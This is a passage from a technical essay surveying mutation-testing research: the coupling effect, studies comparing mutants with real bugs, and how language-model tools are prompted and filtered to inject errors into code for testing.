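act = (q2 == q4)   # both changes
```

Budd and colleagues chose eight of the 16 possible sets of answers as tests. These tests kill both single-change mutants, along with every other mutant that replaces a single variable or negates the comparison. But the version with both changes passes all eight, because in each test the first and third answers match if and only if the second and fourth do. Any of the other eight sets would expose it. The coupling effect is therefore at best a statement about what usually happens.

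"Small" in these arguments refers to the program's text, and a small change can have a large effect. Bybro describes Offutt and Hayes's measure of this effect, semantic size, which is the share of inputs on which a fault gives the wrong output. In `count_between`, changing `<=` to `<` matters only when a value lies exactly on a bound, but changing `+=` to `-=` makes every answer wrong except zero. Offutt and Hayes found an average semantic size of about 32% for mutants from a reduced set of operators and 40% for the rest. Many mutants are therefore easy to kill, and a high score on them is little evidence that the tests would catch faults that appear on one input in a thousand.

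### Combining small faults

Researchers have tested the coupling effect mostly by combining mutants. A mutant with one change is a first-order mutant, one with two changes is a second-order mutant, and so on. Lipton and Sayward sampled second-, third- and fourth-order mutants of a small program called FIND, and found that tests good enough for the first-order mutants were also good enough for the samples.

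In a more thorough study, Offutt (1992) added two small programs, MID and TRITYP, built tests that killed the first-order mutants, and ran those tests on every second-order mutant and a sample of third-order ones. Jia and Harman report that the tests killed over 99% of both. Bybro reports that a program that classifies triangles had 951 first-order and 350,982 second-order mutants, and that the tests killed all but ten of the second-order mutants.

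The result is less surprising than the number makes it look, because a test that kills one of the two changes will normally kill the pair as well, unless the second change cancels the first. The experiment shows that faults seldom cancel out, but not that real complex bugs resemble pairs of random mutants. Offutt himself distinguished the mutation coupling effect, which concerns complex mutants, from the general coupling effect, which concerns complex faults of any origin. His data support the first but are only indirect evidence for the second.

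### When one fault hides another

There are two theories of why cancellation is rare. Both treat a program as a chain of mathematical functions, each passing its result to the next.

Wah assumes that every function in the chain has the same number n of possible inputs and outputs, that different inputs give different outputs, and that any function is equally likely to replace a correct one. Under these assumptions, if a test exposes each of two faults on its own, the chance that it misses them when they occur together is about 1/n. With two such tests, the chance falls to about 1/n². Wah also found that the coupling effect weakens as the number of functions in the chain approaches n.

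*The Theory of Composite Faults*, by Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, drops some of these assumptions and considers one pair of functions at a time. Suppose a program runs g and passes the result to h. On some test input, a fault in g makes it return the wrong value, and the test fails. A second fault, in h, would hide the first only if the faulty h turned that wrong value into the right final answer.

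If h has m possible inputs and n possible outputs, there are nᵐ functions that could take its place. Fixing the output for one particular input leaves nᵐ⁻¹ of them. The share that would hide the fault is therefore

nᵐ⁻¹ / nᵐ = 1/n

If h can return a thousand different values, one faulty version in a thousand hides the fault on that test. If h returns only yes or no, as in the example with the four questions, half of the faulty versions hide it.

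Loops don't change the 1/n figure. After one pass, 1/n of the wrong values have become correct by accident. On the next pass, 1/n of those stay correct and 1/n of the remaining wrong values become correct, so the total share is still 1/n² + (n − 1)/n² = 1/n. Gopinath and colleagues conclude, contrary to Wah, that hiding doesn't become more common in larger systems.

Their least realistic assumption is that every faulty function is equally likely. A programmer may well put a small bug into a sorting function, but is very unlikely to write a random shuffle by mistake. Gopinath and colleagues argue that this makes it even rarer for one fault to hide another. A faulty h that is close to the correct h gives the same output on most inputs, so if the correct h turns a wrong value into a wrong answer, the faulty one probably will too. They could not put probabilities on this, however.

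Their theory also leaves out faults that cannot be separated. Their example is a line that swaps two variables:

```python
x, y = y, x   # correct
x, y = x, y   # faulty: nothing happens
```

The text differs in two places, but the faulty line cannot be split into two steps that each contain one of the faults. When faults interact like this, the inputs that expose the combination may be entirely different from those that expose either fault alone. Gopinath and colleagues treat such a combination as a new simple fault. This weakens the original argument, because a tester who has killed every mutant on a list cannot know that the list contained every simple fault.

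To test the theory on faults that no mutation operator had made, Gopinath and colleagues undid past changes, one at a time, in 25 open-source Java libraries from the Apache Commons project. They kept each reversal that compiled and made at least one test fail, then combined these reversals in random pairs. *The Theory of Composite Faults* reports that, across 1,126 pairs, about 99.9% of the tests that failed on the separate faults also failed on the pair. In the mathematics library, where they combined up to 64 reversals at once, about 99% of such tests still failed.

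These averages are less general than they look. Two changes drawn at random from a large library will often lie in unrelated parts of it, where neither could hide the other, and the averaging method gives most weight to faults that many tests catch. In the BeanUtils library, an average of 4.8 tests failed on the separate faults but only 1.6 on the pairs, so two thirds of the failures disappeared. Those pairs used only five reversals, so the result may be peculiar to one piece of code, but it shows that interacting faults can often hide each other.

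### A model told to break correct code

The competent-programmer hypothesis is about people who are trying to write correct code. It therefore gives no reason to expect nearly correct code from a model instructed to plant a bug.

The condition itself can still hold. The proof requires only a correct program close to the faulty one, and for an injected error that program is the code the model started from. If the model changed one line, the faulty version is one line from correct. How much models change has to be measured, but whoever requests the errors can reject any edit above a chosen size. The injection procedure can therefore ensure closeness, whereas for human bugs closeness is a claim about how people work, which studies of real fixes can support or refute.

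Rule-made mutants also don't come from an attempt to write correct code. An operator that replaces `<=` with `<` produces mutants close to the original because it makes one change at a time. The small size of an injected error is therefore not evidence that it resembles a human bug.

Budd and colleagues wanted the set Φ to reflect the errors that a competent programmer could have made in writing P, not just to contain programs close to P. Any program can be changed by a vast number of small edits, and people make only some of them by mistake. A model could change a single line every time and still introduce errors that no programmer would make. The competent-programmer hypothesis does not rule this out, because it describes how close programmers' code is to a correct program, not which mistakes they make.

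This hardly matters to someone who only wants to find gaps in the tests, because under the proof, a tester can add any program to the set that the tests must distinguish from P. Unless the added program is equivalent to P, either the existing tests already distinguish it or it requires a new test. Injected errors can therefore extend a list of mutants without weakening the argument. The score, however, is a proportion, so adding a hundred easy or a hundred difficult errors will change it even if the tests stay the same.

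The coupling effect applies more directly to model-injected errors, because it is about programs and tests. A `<` in place of `<=` fails the same tests whether a person or a model wrote it. Authorship matters only if models produce different faults than people do, or the same faults in different proportions.

Some injected errors are small but still fall outside the evidence for coupling. Tests A, B, D and F for `count_between` kill all six non-equivalent mutants in the table, for a score of 100%. The injected `set()` error passes all four tests because none of them includes a repeated value. It isn't a combination of the mutants in the table, so Offutt's results don't apply to it. The same is true of some human bugs. Tests A, B and F alone would still score 100%, but they would also miss the human bug, which mishandles reversed bounds.

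Selection is a more serious problem for the transfer. The coupling experiments drew fault combinations at random or tried them all, and the theories assume that no one chooses the faults. But people who inject errors often choose them. For example, the system that Foster and colleagues described at Meta kept only the model-written versions that passed every existing test. The same filter would reduce Offutt's second-order mutants to the ten survivors, and the coupling effect would appear to fail in every case.

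Instructions can have a similar effect before any filter applies. A model that can read the code and is asked for a subtle bug may look for exactly the combinations that random sampling almost never finds. Such combinations exist. Jia and Harman call a higher-order mutant "subsuming" if it is harder to kill than the single changes it consists of, and 56 of the 1,126 pairs in the Apache Commons experiment were subsuming. Langdon and colleagues used an automated search and found realistic higher-order mutants that were harder to kill than any first-order mutant. A person given the same instructions could look for such faults too, so a model doesn't have to be unlike a human programmer to produce them.

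The results of Gopinath and colleagues are useful for a different purpose, planting several errors in one program. Their theory doesn't require the faults to be small, and their experiment used human-written changes. So if the tests catch each of two injected errors separately, they will usually catch the two together, at least when the errors lie in different parts of the code. An examiner who puts five errors into one file for a reviewer has less reason for confidence. If all five are in the same short function, they may interact like the two changes in the swap, and the file will then contain different bugs from those on the answer sheet.

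## How well mutants match human bugs

Many human bugs could not have been made by any mutation operator, so an injected error that no operator could have made is not necessarily a new kind of error. Any comparison has to start from how many human bugs the operators miss. Some researchers have compared the text of bug fixes with the edits that operators make, and found that most fixes match none of them. Others have checked whether tests that kill mutants also expose real bugs, and found that about seven in ten real bugs are coupled to at least one mutant.

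### The text of bug fixes

For *Mutations*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce collected more than 5,000 C, Java, Python and Haskell projects from GitHub, with their full change histories. They labelled 1,200 changes per language by hand as bug fixes or something else, trained a classifier on most of these, and used it to sort the unlabelled changes. Then they drew random samples of 1,000 changes each.

They measured size in tokens, the smallest meaningful pieces of code, such as a name, a number or an operator. `count += 1` has three tokens. A fix may edit several places, so they measured each edit separately, averaging the number of tokens it removed and the number it added. Replacing `<=` with `<` removes one token and adds one, so its size is 1.

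In bug fixes, the average edit was 4.2 tokens long in C and Java, 4.4 in Python and 4.5 in Haskell. For fixes that changed only one place, which should most resemble mutants, the averages ranged from 3.1 to 3.9. Gopinath and colleagues therefore put a typical fault at three to four tokens. But long edits raise these averages. In every language, more than half of the edits were at most three tokens long. Between 19% (Python) and 35% (Haskell) were at most one token long, the size of edit that nearly all mutation operators make.

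The researchers also compared each edit with a list of operators adapted from 77 that others had proposed for C. These are the shares for fixes that changed one place, leaving out a small class of under 0.5%:

| Edit that fixed the bug | C | Java | Python | Haskell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced one variable with another | 15.9% | 18.4% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Changed a constant | 11.9% | 10.8% | 14.2% | 8.1% |
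| Swapped a variable for a constant, or the reverse | 5.4% | 3.6% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| Replaced an operator, negated a value, or added or subtracted 1 | 2.7% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Matched no operator on the list | 63.7% | 65.2% | 66.0% | 80.0% |

The edits best known from mutation testing, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, are rare. Most of the matches involve variables, which the mutation tools PIT and Major do not replace by default. Without the two rows that involve variables, only 9 to 15% of the edits would match. Similarly, in an older study that Gopinath and colleagues cite, 21% of 296 errors in the typesetting program TeX were single-token mistakes.

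These figures are rough because the classifier recognised 73% of the bug fixes and 81% of the other changes in held-out data, so many of the sampled "fixes" were probably something else. Such misclassification is unlikely to explain the mismatch with mutants, because hand-labelled bug fixes were even longer, averaging 6.5 to 10.7 tokens. It may help explain why edits that only removed code made up 11 to 19% of the one-place fixes, whereas only 2.7% of the faults in Durães and Madeira's field study were extraneous constructs.

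Counting tokens also overstates how much mutants differ from human bugs of omission, because an operator that deletes statements can reproduce the omission of a ten-token statement in one step.

Gopinath and colleagues conclude that the competent-programmer hypothesis may not apply to the text of programs. They distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. The stronger version, that a large program as a whole starts out close to correct, is plainly false. Mutation testing needs only the weaker version, that each fault by itself is close to correct code. Their data contradict the weaker version if "close" means one token. But three or four tokens are still a small change in a program of several thousand, so the data are compatible with the looser 1970s wording, "a few small changes from correct". The data do rule out the idea that one-token mutants include most of the mistakes programmers make.

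They also raise a doubt about the coupling effect, which Offutt had tested only on combined mutants. Real bugs might be concentrated among the few complex faults that tests for simple mutants miss, and only experiments with real bugs can show whether they are.

### Unlike in form, alike in behaviour

A bug can look nothing like a mutant and still fail the same tests. In the calendar now in use, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. In Python, where `%` gives the remainder of a division, a function could check this in one line:

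```python
return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)   # correct
return y % 4 == 0                                      # human bug: century rule forgotten
return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 >= 0)   # rule-made mutant: == became >=
```

The human bug leaves out a dozen tokens, not counting parentheses, and the mutant changes one, but they behave the same way. The remainder after dividing by 400 is never negative, so the mutant's last condition is always true and the mutant, like the bug, treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. Both are wrong about 1900 and right about 2000, 2023 and 2024. Any test that kills the mutant has to use a year like 1900, so it also exposes the bug.

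Real bugs and mutants seldom match this exactly, and the experiments on coupling don't require them to.

### Real faults and planted faults in C

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared how easily tests catch mutants and real bugs. They mainly studied Space, a program of about 5,900 lines developed at the European Space Agency, with 38 known bugs found during testing and use. They drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each. On average, a suite caught 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real bugs.

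Similar averages don't mean that the suites that kill the most mutants also find the most bugs. The share of mutants that a suite caught varied from 65% to 82%, but the share of real faults varied from 53% to 97%. Namin and Kakarla later studied Space with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between the two rates, as Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) report in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*

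Andrews and colleagues also used seven small programs in which people had planted faults by hand, trying to make them realistic. There, the suites caught on average 90 to 99% of the mutants but only 63 to 93% of the planted faults. On average, a single test had a 14% chance of exposing a real fault in Space and a 3.5% chance of exposing one of the planted faults.

Selection accounts for part of this gap. The people who assembled the planted faults had discarded 38% of the original set because too many tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to catch. Andrews and colleagues nevertheless warn that experiments with planted faults will underestimate how well tests find real bugs. Errors injected by language models could also turn out harder to find than human bugs because they were planted on purpose or filtered afterwards, rather than because a model wrote them.

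### How many real bugs are coupled to mutants

Space is a single program, but Just and colleagues studied 357 bugs from five open-source Java programs, which formed an early version of the Defects4J collection. For every bug, the developers had written at least one test that fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. The researchers made mutants of the fixed version and ran the test suite with and without that test. If adding the test killed at least one more mutant, they counted the bug as coupled. They found that 262 of the bugs (73%) were coupled, and they read the other 95 to find out why they were not.

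Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) ran a similar study, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, on 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google, in C++, Java, Python and Go. Google's developers see surviving mutants as comments during code review. To find out whether such a comment could have prevented the bug, the researchers counted a mutant only if it existed in both the buggy and the fixed version, survived the tests that existed before the fix, and was killed by the tests that came with the fix. They found at least one such mutant for 1,043 of the bugs (69%), then read a random 50 of the remaining 459.

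| | 357 Java bugs (Just and colleagues) | 1,502 Google bugs (Petrović and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled to at least one mutant | 73% | 69% |
| Not coupled: an existing operator is too weak | 7% | about 9% |
| Not coupled: an operator is missing | 2% | about 8% |
| Not coupled: no suitable operator exists | 18% | about 14% |

The last three Google figures are estimates for all 459 bugs, extrapolated from a sample of 50. With a sample that small, the true value of the 14% figure could easily be 10% or 18%.

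Stronger operators could, for example, delete `return` statements, which most tools leave alone because the result often fails to compile. They could also swap two arguments of the same type, or replace a library call with a similar one. In one of the Java bugs, for instance, the code looked for the first dot in a name when it needed the last. Many of the operators missing at Google involved wrong identifiers, and Petrović and colleagues had left these out because they can easily quadruple the number of mutants. The share of coupled bugs therefore depends partly on how many mutants the tester is willing to run.

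Both headline figures may overstate how well mutants match human bugs. Just and colleagues found that coupling depended partly on whether the added test ran new code. When the test ran lines that no other test had run, it killed extra mutants in 209 of 222 cases (94%), with an average of 28 extra mutants. When it ran no new lines, it killed extra mutants in 153 of 258 cases (59%), with an average of only two.

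The Google researchers used only code that tests already ran, but they did not remove unrelated changes from the fixes. The median fix changed 46.5 lines in three files, compared with four lines for a Defects4J patch. Some mutants may therefore have counted as coupled because of tests for other changes made alongside the fix.

### Bugs that no operator reaches

Just and colleagues found no suitable mutation operator for 63 Java bugs. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to modify or rewrite it. Petrović and colleagues similarly write that mutants help check whether a program implements an algorithm correctly, but not whether it is the right algorithm. Another seven of the 63 bugs consisted of extra code, such as special handling for a case that needed none. Mutation operators don't produce such bugs because they change or delete existing code rather than add special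 cases.

Some of the others are short. This one comes from a mathematics library:

```java
if (u * v == 0)              // buggy
if ((u == 0) || (v == 0))    // fixed
```

Both lines are meant to check whether `u` or `v` is zero. But if both are 32-bit integers equal to 65,536, their product is too large to store. Java keeps only the last 32 bits, which are all zeros, so the buggy line wrongly reports a zero. Just and colleagues list such numerical errors among the bugs that mutants can hardly simulate.

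In another case, a table for converting special characters to HTML listed the code for Ê next to the letter Ë. A mutation operator that changes text typically replaces it with a fixed default, such as an empty string, rather than the specific wrong letter in this bug. The bug is therefore not coupled to a mutant, even though it is just as small as one. The leap-year bug is much larger but behaves exactly like a mutant.

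Sometimes a bug is not counted as coupled to mutants because other tests already kill the relevant ones. A charting program read the length of a list directly, when it should have called a method that first checks whether the list exists. Other tests had already killed every mutant in that method, so the test that exposed the bug killed no additional ones. With a weaker test suite, the same bug would have counted as coupled.

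### The effect of test-suite size

Just and colleagues also compared 35,141 automatically generated test suites and found that those with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real bug. The correlation was usually moderate or strong. In four of the five programs, it was stronger than the correlation for statement coverage, the share of the code that the tests run.

But a larger test suite will kill more mutants and also find more bugs, even if someone picked all the tests at random. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, checked how much of the correlation comes from size alone. They used 231 of the Java bugs and 68 bugs from four C programs, and drew 10,000 random suites at a time from large pools of tests. Most correlations between mutation score and detecting the bug lay between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites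 varied in size, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 when the suites were the same size.

They explain this by comparing each mutant with each bug using the Ochiai coefficient, which is 1 when exactly the same tests fail on both. Half of the bugs had at least one closely matching mutant, with a coefficient of 0.9 or more. But only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5. In a program with 10,000 mutants, that would be about 100. A test that killed all 100 and exposed the bug would raise the mutation score by only one percentage point, and differences in how many of the other 9,900 were killed could easily outweigh that.

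Mutation scores can still be useful despite the weak correlation. Papadakis and colleagues took test suites of equal size and compared the 10% that had the highest mutation scores with randomly chosen suites. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were on average 11 percentage points more likely to detect a Java bug and 46 points more likely to detect a C bug. There was no significant improvement for 40% of the Java bugs and 13% of the C bugs.

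Requiring test suites to be the same size is also strict, because testers usually raise a mutation score by writing more tests, and fixing the size removes part of the benefit they would get in practice. It is the right condition for testing whether the score provides information beyond the number of tests.

### Starting from buggy code

Many of these experiments make their mutants from the fixed program, but a tester who doesn't yet know about a bug has only the buggy one. Using the fixed program assumes that a test suite will achieve similar coverage on both versions. Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues (2017) call this the Clean Program Assumption in *An Empirical Study on Mutation, Statement and Branch Coverage Fault Revelation*, and they found that it does not always hold.

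The leap-year function shows how it can fail. Suppose the only tests are for 2023 and 2024. The `>=` mutant of the correct line survives both, so the tester knows to try a year like 1900. The buggy line, `y % 4 == 0`, has no such mutant because it lacks the code that the mutant changes. The two tests kill all the usual mutants of the buggy line except equivalent ones, so the tester has no reason to add a third test. Omissions are especially prone to this problem because a tool cannot mutate missing code.

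Titcheu Chekam and colleagues therefore measured coverage on the faulty versions. They compared four common ways of judging a test suite, and suites that did well on strong mutation, the usual form of mutation testing, still revealed the most faults. But suites began to reveal significantly more faults only when coverage was relatively high. An increase in the mutation score from 40% to 50% may therefore be weak evidence that a suite catches more real bugs, even if an increase from 85% to 95% is good evidence.

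Petrović and colleagues avoid the assumption by requiring each mutant to exist in the buggy version as well. Their 69% is therefore the better estimate of how often mutants could have warned someone in advance. The 73% from Just and colleagues is how often a mutant of the correct program behaves somewhat like the bug. Error injection is closer to this second setup, since a model normally starts from code that people believe to be correct.

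### Whether coupling is enough

Researchers draw different conclusions from these results. Andrews and colleagues consider how well a test suite detects mutants a good indication of how well it finds real faults. Just and colleagues think mutants can replace real faults when comparing test suites, but caution that a suite cut down without lowering its mutation score may still find fewer real faults. Papadakis and colleagues consider it problematic to replace real faults with mutants in experiments, but recommend mutants as a guide for improving tests.

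Much of the disagreement is about how many mutants have to resemble a bug. Just and colleagues call a bug coupled if the test that exposes it also detects even one mutant out of hundreds. Papadakis and colleagues consider all the mutants and find that nearly all of them are not detected by the same tests as the bug, which can be true even when the bug is coupled.

Which finding matters depends on how the mutants are used. A developer who looks at surviving mutants one by one needs only one that is coupled to a real bug, since the test that kills it may also catch the bug. At Google, developers see at most one mutant per line and no overall score. Anyone who uses the score to predict how well tests catch real bugs needs the whole set of mutants to behave like those bugs, and the coupling that Just and colleagues measured doesn't show this.

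Coupling also doesn't measure how easily reviewers notice a fault, since they read code instead of running tests. The two faulty leap-year lines fail the same tests, but a reader may well notice `y % 400 >= 0`, which is a strange thing to write, and miss the line that omits the century rule. The form of a fault therefore matters when evaluating reviewers, which may be one reason to prefer planted faults that look like human ones. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, describe research that uses machine learning to produce such faults, on the premise that a fault that looks real is realistic. The leap-year bug and the misplaced Ê are both reasons to doubt that premise for tests.

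### A yardstick for injected errors

Most human bug fixes match no mutation operator. In Java, 65% of the one-place fixes matched none of the operators that Gopinath and colleagues used. Injected errors are therefore unusual in this respect only if they fall outside the operators more often than human faults do, measured in the same way. For example, errors injected into Java code would be like human bugs if 65 of 100 matched none of those operators, but would differ if 95 did.

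The comparison has to use the same mutation operators and the same language, because the share of human bugs outside the operator list varies with both. That share rises from 65% to 87% when the variable operators are removed, and in Haskell it is 80% even with them included.

For behaviour, the corresponding figure is 27%, the share of Java bugs that were not coupled to any mutant. Even if the true rates were the same, the share in a sample of 100 injected errors could fall between about 17% and 36% by chance. The comparison also requires similar test suites, because a stronger suite can leave a bug with no mutant to be coupled to.

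Injected errors can also match mutation operators less often than human bugs do. The human rate for Java is 35%, so a model's errors would differ from it by 65 percentage points if they all matched an operator, but by only 35 points if none did.

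## How models are made to inject errors, and how the procedure shapes the result

The people who use a model to inject errors decide which code to give it, what it may change and which results to discard. Any of these decisions can make the resulting set of errors look more or less like human bugs, so a comparison has to begin with the procedure.

### Filling in a blank

*Efficient Mutation Testing via Pre-Trained Language Models* (Khanfir, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) describes µBERT, the first mutation tool built on a pre-trained language model. It uses CodeBERT, a small model trained to fill in hidden pieces of code. µBERT reads a Java class, hides one token at a time and takes CodeBERT's five most likely replacements. For the hidden number in `int a = 1;`, they are 0, 1, b, 2 and 10. µBERT drops the 1 because it restores the original, along with duplicates and anything that doesn't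 compile. Each remaining replacement produces a mutant. These mutants are not quite injected errors in the sense used here, because CodeBERT is trained to predict the right token and µBERT keeps the wrong predictions.

µBERT hides operators, variables, constants and method names, but not keywords such as `if`, and it skips imports and declarations. Every blank gets filled, so the tool has almost no way to leave out a statement. To get larger errors, Khanfir and colleagues added a rule that attaches a second condition to an existing one, turning `if (a == b)` into something like `if (a == b || b > 0)`. CodeBERT then fills blanks in the longer condition.

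iBiR, an earlier tool from the same group, starts from a bug report. It searches for the code that best matches the report's wording and applies common fix patterns there in reverse. If programmers often fix a bug by adding a check for a missing value, iBiR removes such a check. The report determines where the error goes, and past human fixes determine its form.

*LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2024) replaces one piece of a JavaScript program with the word PLACEHOLDER and prompts a model to fill the gap with a bug. The model sees the missing fragment and up to 200 lines of surrounding code. It must suggest three buggy replacements that behave differently from the original, and explain each. The tool discards suggestions that are not valid JavaScript, repeat an earlier one or restore the original.

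The placeholder can replace the condition of an `if` or a loop, another part of a loop's header, or the function name or arguments in a call. If the tool worked on Python, it could produce the injected error in `count_between`, the counting function from the first section, because the placeholder could replace `values` in the loop header and a model could fill it with `set(values)`. The tool could not turn `count += 1` into `count -= 1`, because the placeholder cannot replace any part of that statement. It also could not easily produce the human bug, which drops two whole function calls.

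### Choosing the lines

*Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes BugFarm, a tool designed to create bugs that fool models trained to detect them. BugFarm uses one model to choose where to put a bug and another to write it. To choose the location, it runs a Java method through a small model such as CodeBERT and extracts the attention weights, which reflect how much each token contributes to the model's internal representation of the code. It marks the 10% of tokens with the lowest weights, then selects the 10% of statements with the highest proportion of those tokens.

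BugFarm then gives a larger model, GPT-3.5-turbo, the whole method and the numbers of the selected statements, and prompts it to write three buggy versions that change only those statements. BugFarm discards any version that it cannot parse or in which a changed statement is no longer among the least attended.

Ibrahimzada and colleagues compared BugFarm's bugs with µBERT's on 15 Java projects. In 13 of the projects, µBERT's bugs involved an average of 2.0 statements. A replaced statement presumably counts twice, once as removed and once as added, so a tool that changes one place at a time should average 2.0. BugFarm's averages ranged from 2.6 to 4.0.

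None of BugFarm's bugs consisted only of deleted statements, compared with 0.02% of µBERT's and 12% of those from LEAM, a tool that learned its edits from real bugs. About 30% of the human bugs in Defects4J have a fix that only adds lines, so these bugs amount to deletions from the correct code. We can infer little from this gap about what the models would do without constraints. µBERT has to fill every blank, and BugFarm's filter rejects changes that shift attention considerably, which Ibrahimzada and colleagues expect deleting a statement to do.

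### Naming the bugs in the request

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, used several procedures on the same 128 Python projects to create exercises for repair agents. For one of them, a model receives a working function and an instruction to rewrite it with a logical bug that will break existing tests. The bug should be subtle and must not change the function's signature, which is its name and parameters. The instruction also suggests kinds of bug, drawn from a list of nine:

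- changing the order of a calculation
- transforming data wrongly, for example by flipping a sign
- assigning a wrong or outdated value
- mishandling an edge case such as an empty list
- altering a condition or loop boundary, for example replacing `<=` with `<`
- shifting an index or loop boundary by one
- changing a constant or default value
- reordering steps
- hiding an error instead of reporting it

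Each request shows three of the nine suggested errors, chosen at random, and a sample rewrite. If a model always followed one of the three at random, each suggestion would account for a ninth of the errors. The two that involve loop boundaries would therefore account for about 22%, whatever the model's own tendencies. The list omits missing function calls, although they were among the most common faults in the field study by Durães and Madeira. A model may ignore the suggestions, but someone who sees only the finished errors cannot tell how often it did.

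The other procedures in SWE-smith produce different populations of faults:

| Procedure | How the error arises | Errors kept | Candidates that broke a test | Median lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested bug | A model rewrites a function to contain a bug | 17,887 | 56% | 3 |
| Rewrite | A model writes a function afresh from its signature and description | 4,173 | 35% | 24 |
| Reversed pull request | A model undoes a past change to the project | 2,344 | 34% | 14 |
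| Procedural edit | A program applies fixed edits, such as removing a loop | 15,641 | 40% | 5 |
| Combination | A program merges several errors from the same file or folder | 10,092 | 97% | 11 |

The model is not asked to add bugs in the rewrites, so its errors there are accidental. Some may not be mistakes, because a description can leave out behaviour that a test checks. The procedural edits are mutants made by rules, and the reversed pull requests restore code that people once had. That older code was not necessarily buggy, since a pull request (a proposed change to a project) may add a feature instead of fixing a bug. A single class profile for all 50,137 errors would therefore mix several of these groups.

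Yang and colleagues generated bugs mainly with one model, OpenAI's o3-mini, so the eightfold difference in size between requested bugs and rewrites is mostly due to the task. The procedure also seems to affect how useful the bugs are for training. A small model resolved 5.7% of real issues after training on solved exercises made from requested bugs, and 8.8% after training on the same number made from rewrites. The margins of error were about 1.5 and 1.7 points, so this evidence is modest, but Sonwane and colleagues also found that accidental bugs made better exercises than deliberate ones.

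Researchers can also ask for bugs that relate to a concern, instead of naming a type of bug. Foster and colleagues at Meta asked for a privacy bug in every method of a class, but engineers who scored 175 of the tests the system then wrote judged only 36% possibly or definitely related to privacy. Many classes may have had no private data to expose.

### Showing the model an example

Meta's request includes a past privacy bug as a worked example, and models can copy examples closely. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* describes a tool that divides a Java method into chunks and searches a collection of 130,000 human bugs for fixes that resemble each chunk. The tool then shows the model these fixes and the bugs they corrected.

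In one case, the retrieved bug was in charting code where a programmer had confused columns with rows. The model changed `getRowCount()` to `getColumnCount()` in the code it was given. A reader would probably find this error very human, and a person had already made nearly the same one. The tool's developers also trained some of their models on 13,760 mutants already known to be coupled to real bugs. Any resemblance between the output and human bugs may therefore come from the examples and the training.

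LLMut, an older tool, includes the same few real bugs as examples in every prompt, which could push the errors towards a handful of forms regardless of the code. SWE-smith's method of reversing pull requests relies most on copying, because the model receives the exact change it has to undo. To check this method, Yang and colleagues tried to recreate 100 human-made tasks from Django, a web framework, and succeeded with 92. In 84 of those 92, exactly the same tests failed as in the original.

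*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) argues that methods based on prompting are limited to the bugs a general model can already produce or to the issues they use as templates. Its alternative is to train a model on many real fixes so that it learns to introduce bugs. This training may well produce more realistic errors, but those errors are less suitable for finding out whether a model's own errors resemble human ones, because the model was trained to imitate human bugs.

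### Keeping some errors and discarding others

SWE-smith keeps an error only if it makes at least one existing test fail, whereas Meta's system keeps an error only if all existing tests still pass. If the tests for `count_between` were A, B, D and F, SWE-smith would keep the `<` error, which makes test B fail, and discard the `set()` error, which none of the four tests catches. Meta's system would do the reverse.

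Filters can also change a class profile. Let p_k be the share of class k among the errors that a model writes, and q_k the fraction of that class that a filter keeps. Class k's share of the remaining errors is then

p_k q_k / (p_1 q_1 + p_2 q_2 + …)

For example, suppose half of a model's errors are wrong conditions and half are missing statements, and the tests catch 40% of the wrong conditions and 80% of the missing statements. From 100 of these errors, a filter that requires a failing test keeps 20 wrong conditions and 40 missing statements, so wrong conditions make up 33% of the result. From the same 100 errors, a filter that requires all tests to pass keeps 30 wrong conditions and 10 missing statements, so wrong conditions make up 75%.

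Harmless edits are an extreme case, because they pass every test. At Meta, 2,246 of the 9,095 versions that compiled and passed were identical to the original code. They made up about 7% of the 31,677 versions the model wrote, but 25% of those the filter kept. Foster and colleagues examined 381 passing versions whose text had changed, and 93 of them only added a comment. One of these comments described a bug that skipped a check for inactive users, but the code was unchanged.

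Some researchers give the model the tests in advance. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* gave the model a short programming problem, a correct solution and a few basic tests. The instructions told it to find valid inputs that the tests didn't cover, plan a minimal change, and work through each test to check that the changed code would still pass. They also banned "magic numbers", such as a special case for one arbitrary input, which would have been an easy way to get past the tests. The researchers then ran a much larger set of tests and counted an error as a success if the code passed the basic tests but failed at least one of the others.

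Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 144 of 164 problems when it could see the basic tests. When it could not, it succeeded on only 20, and on 143 it wrote an error that the basic tests caught. It succeeded on 137 without seeing the tests when it was told why an attempt had failed and could try twice more. A filter with retries therefore also works as an instruction, because the model keeps changing the error until it passes the filter.

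A typical successful error caused between 10% and 30% of the larger test set to fail, whether or not the model had seen the basic tests. The same filter had already removed the easily caught errors from both groups, so this similarity doesn't show that seeing the tests had no effect on how subtle the errors were.

Human bugs in Defects4J usually passed the tests that existed at the time and failed a later one, so the injected errors most like them pass the existing tests but fail a stronger set. The errors in SWE-smith fail existing tests, so they are more like the mistakes programmers fix before anyone else sees them.

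### What a class profile measures

The table below lists the main influences in each procedure.

| Procedure | Kinds of bug named | Place and size | Worked examples | Errors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µBERT | None | One hidden token, sometimes in an added condition | None | Those that compile and differ from the original |
| LLMorpheus | Wrong operators, constants, variables, properties, functions | One condition, or part of a loop header or call | None | Those with valid syntax that differ from the original |
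| BugFarm | None in the published outline of the request | The least attended statements | None in the outline | Those that parse and stay in the least attended statements |
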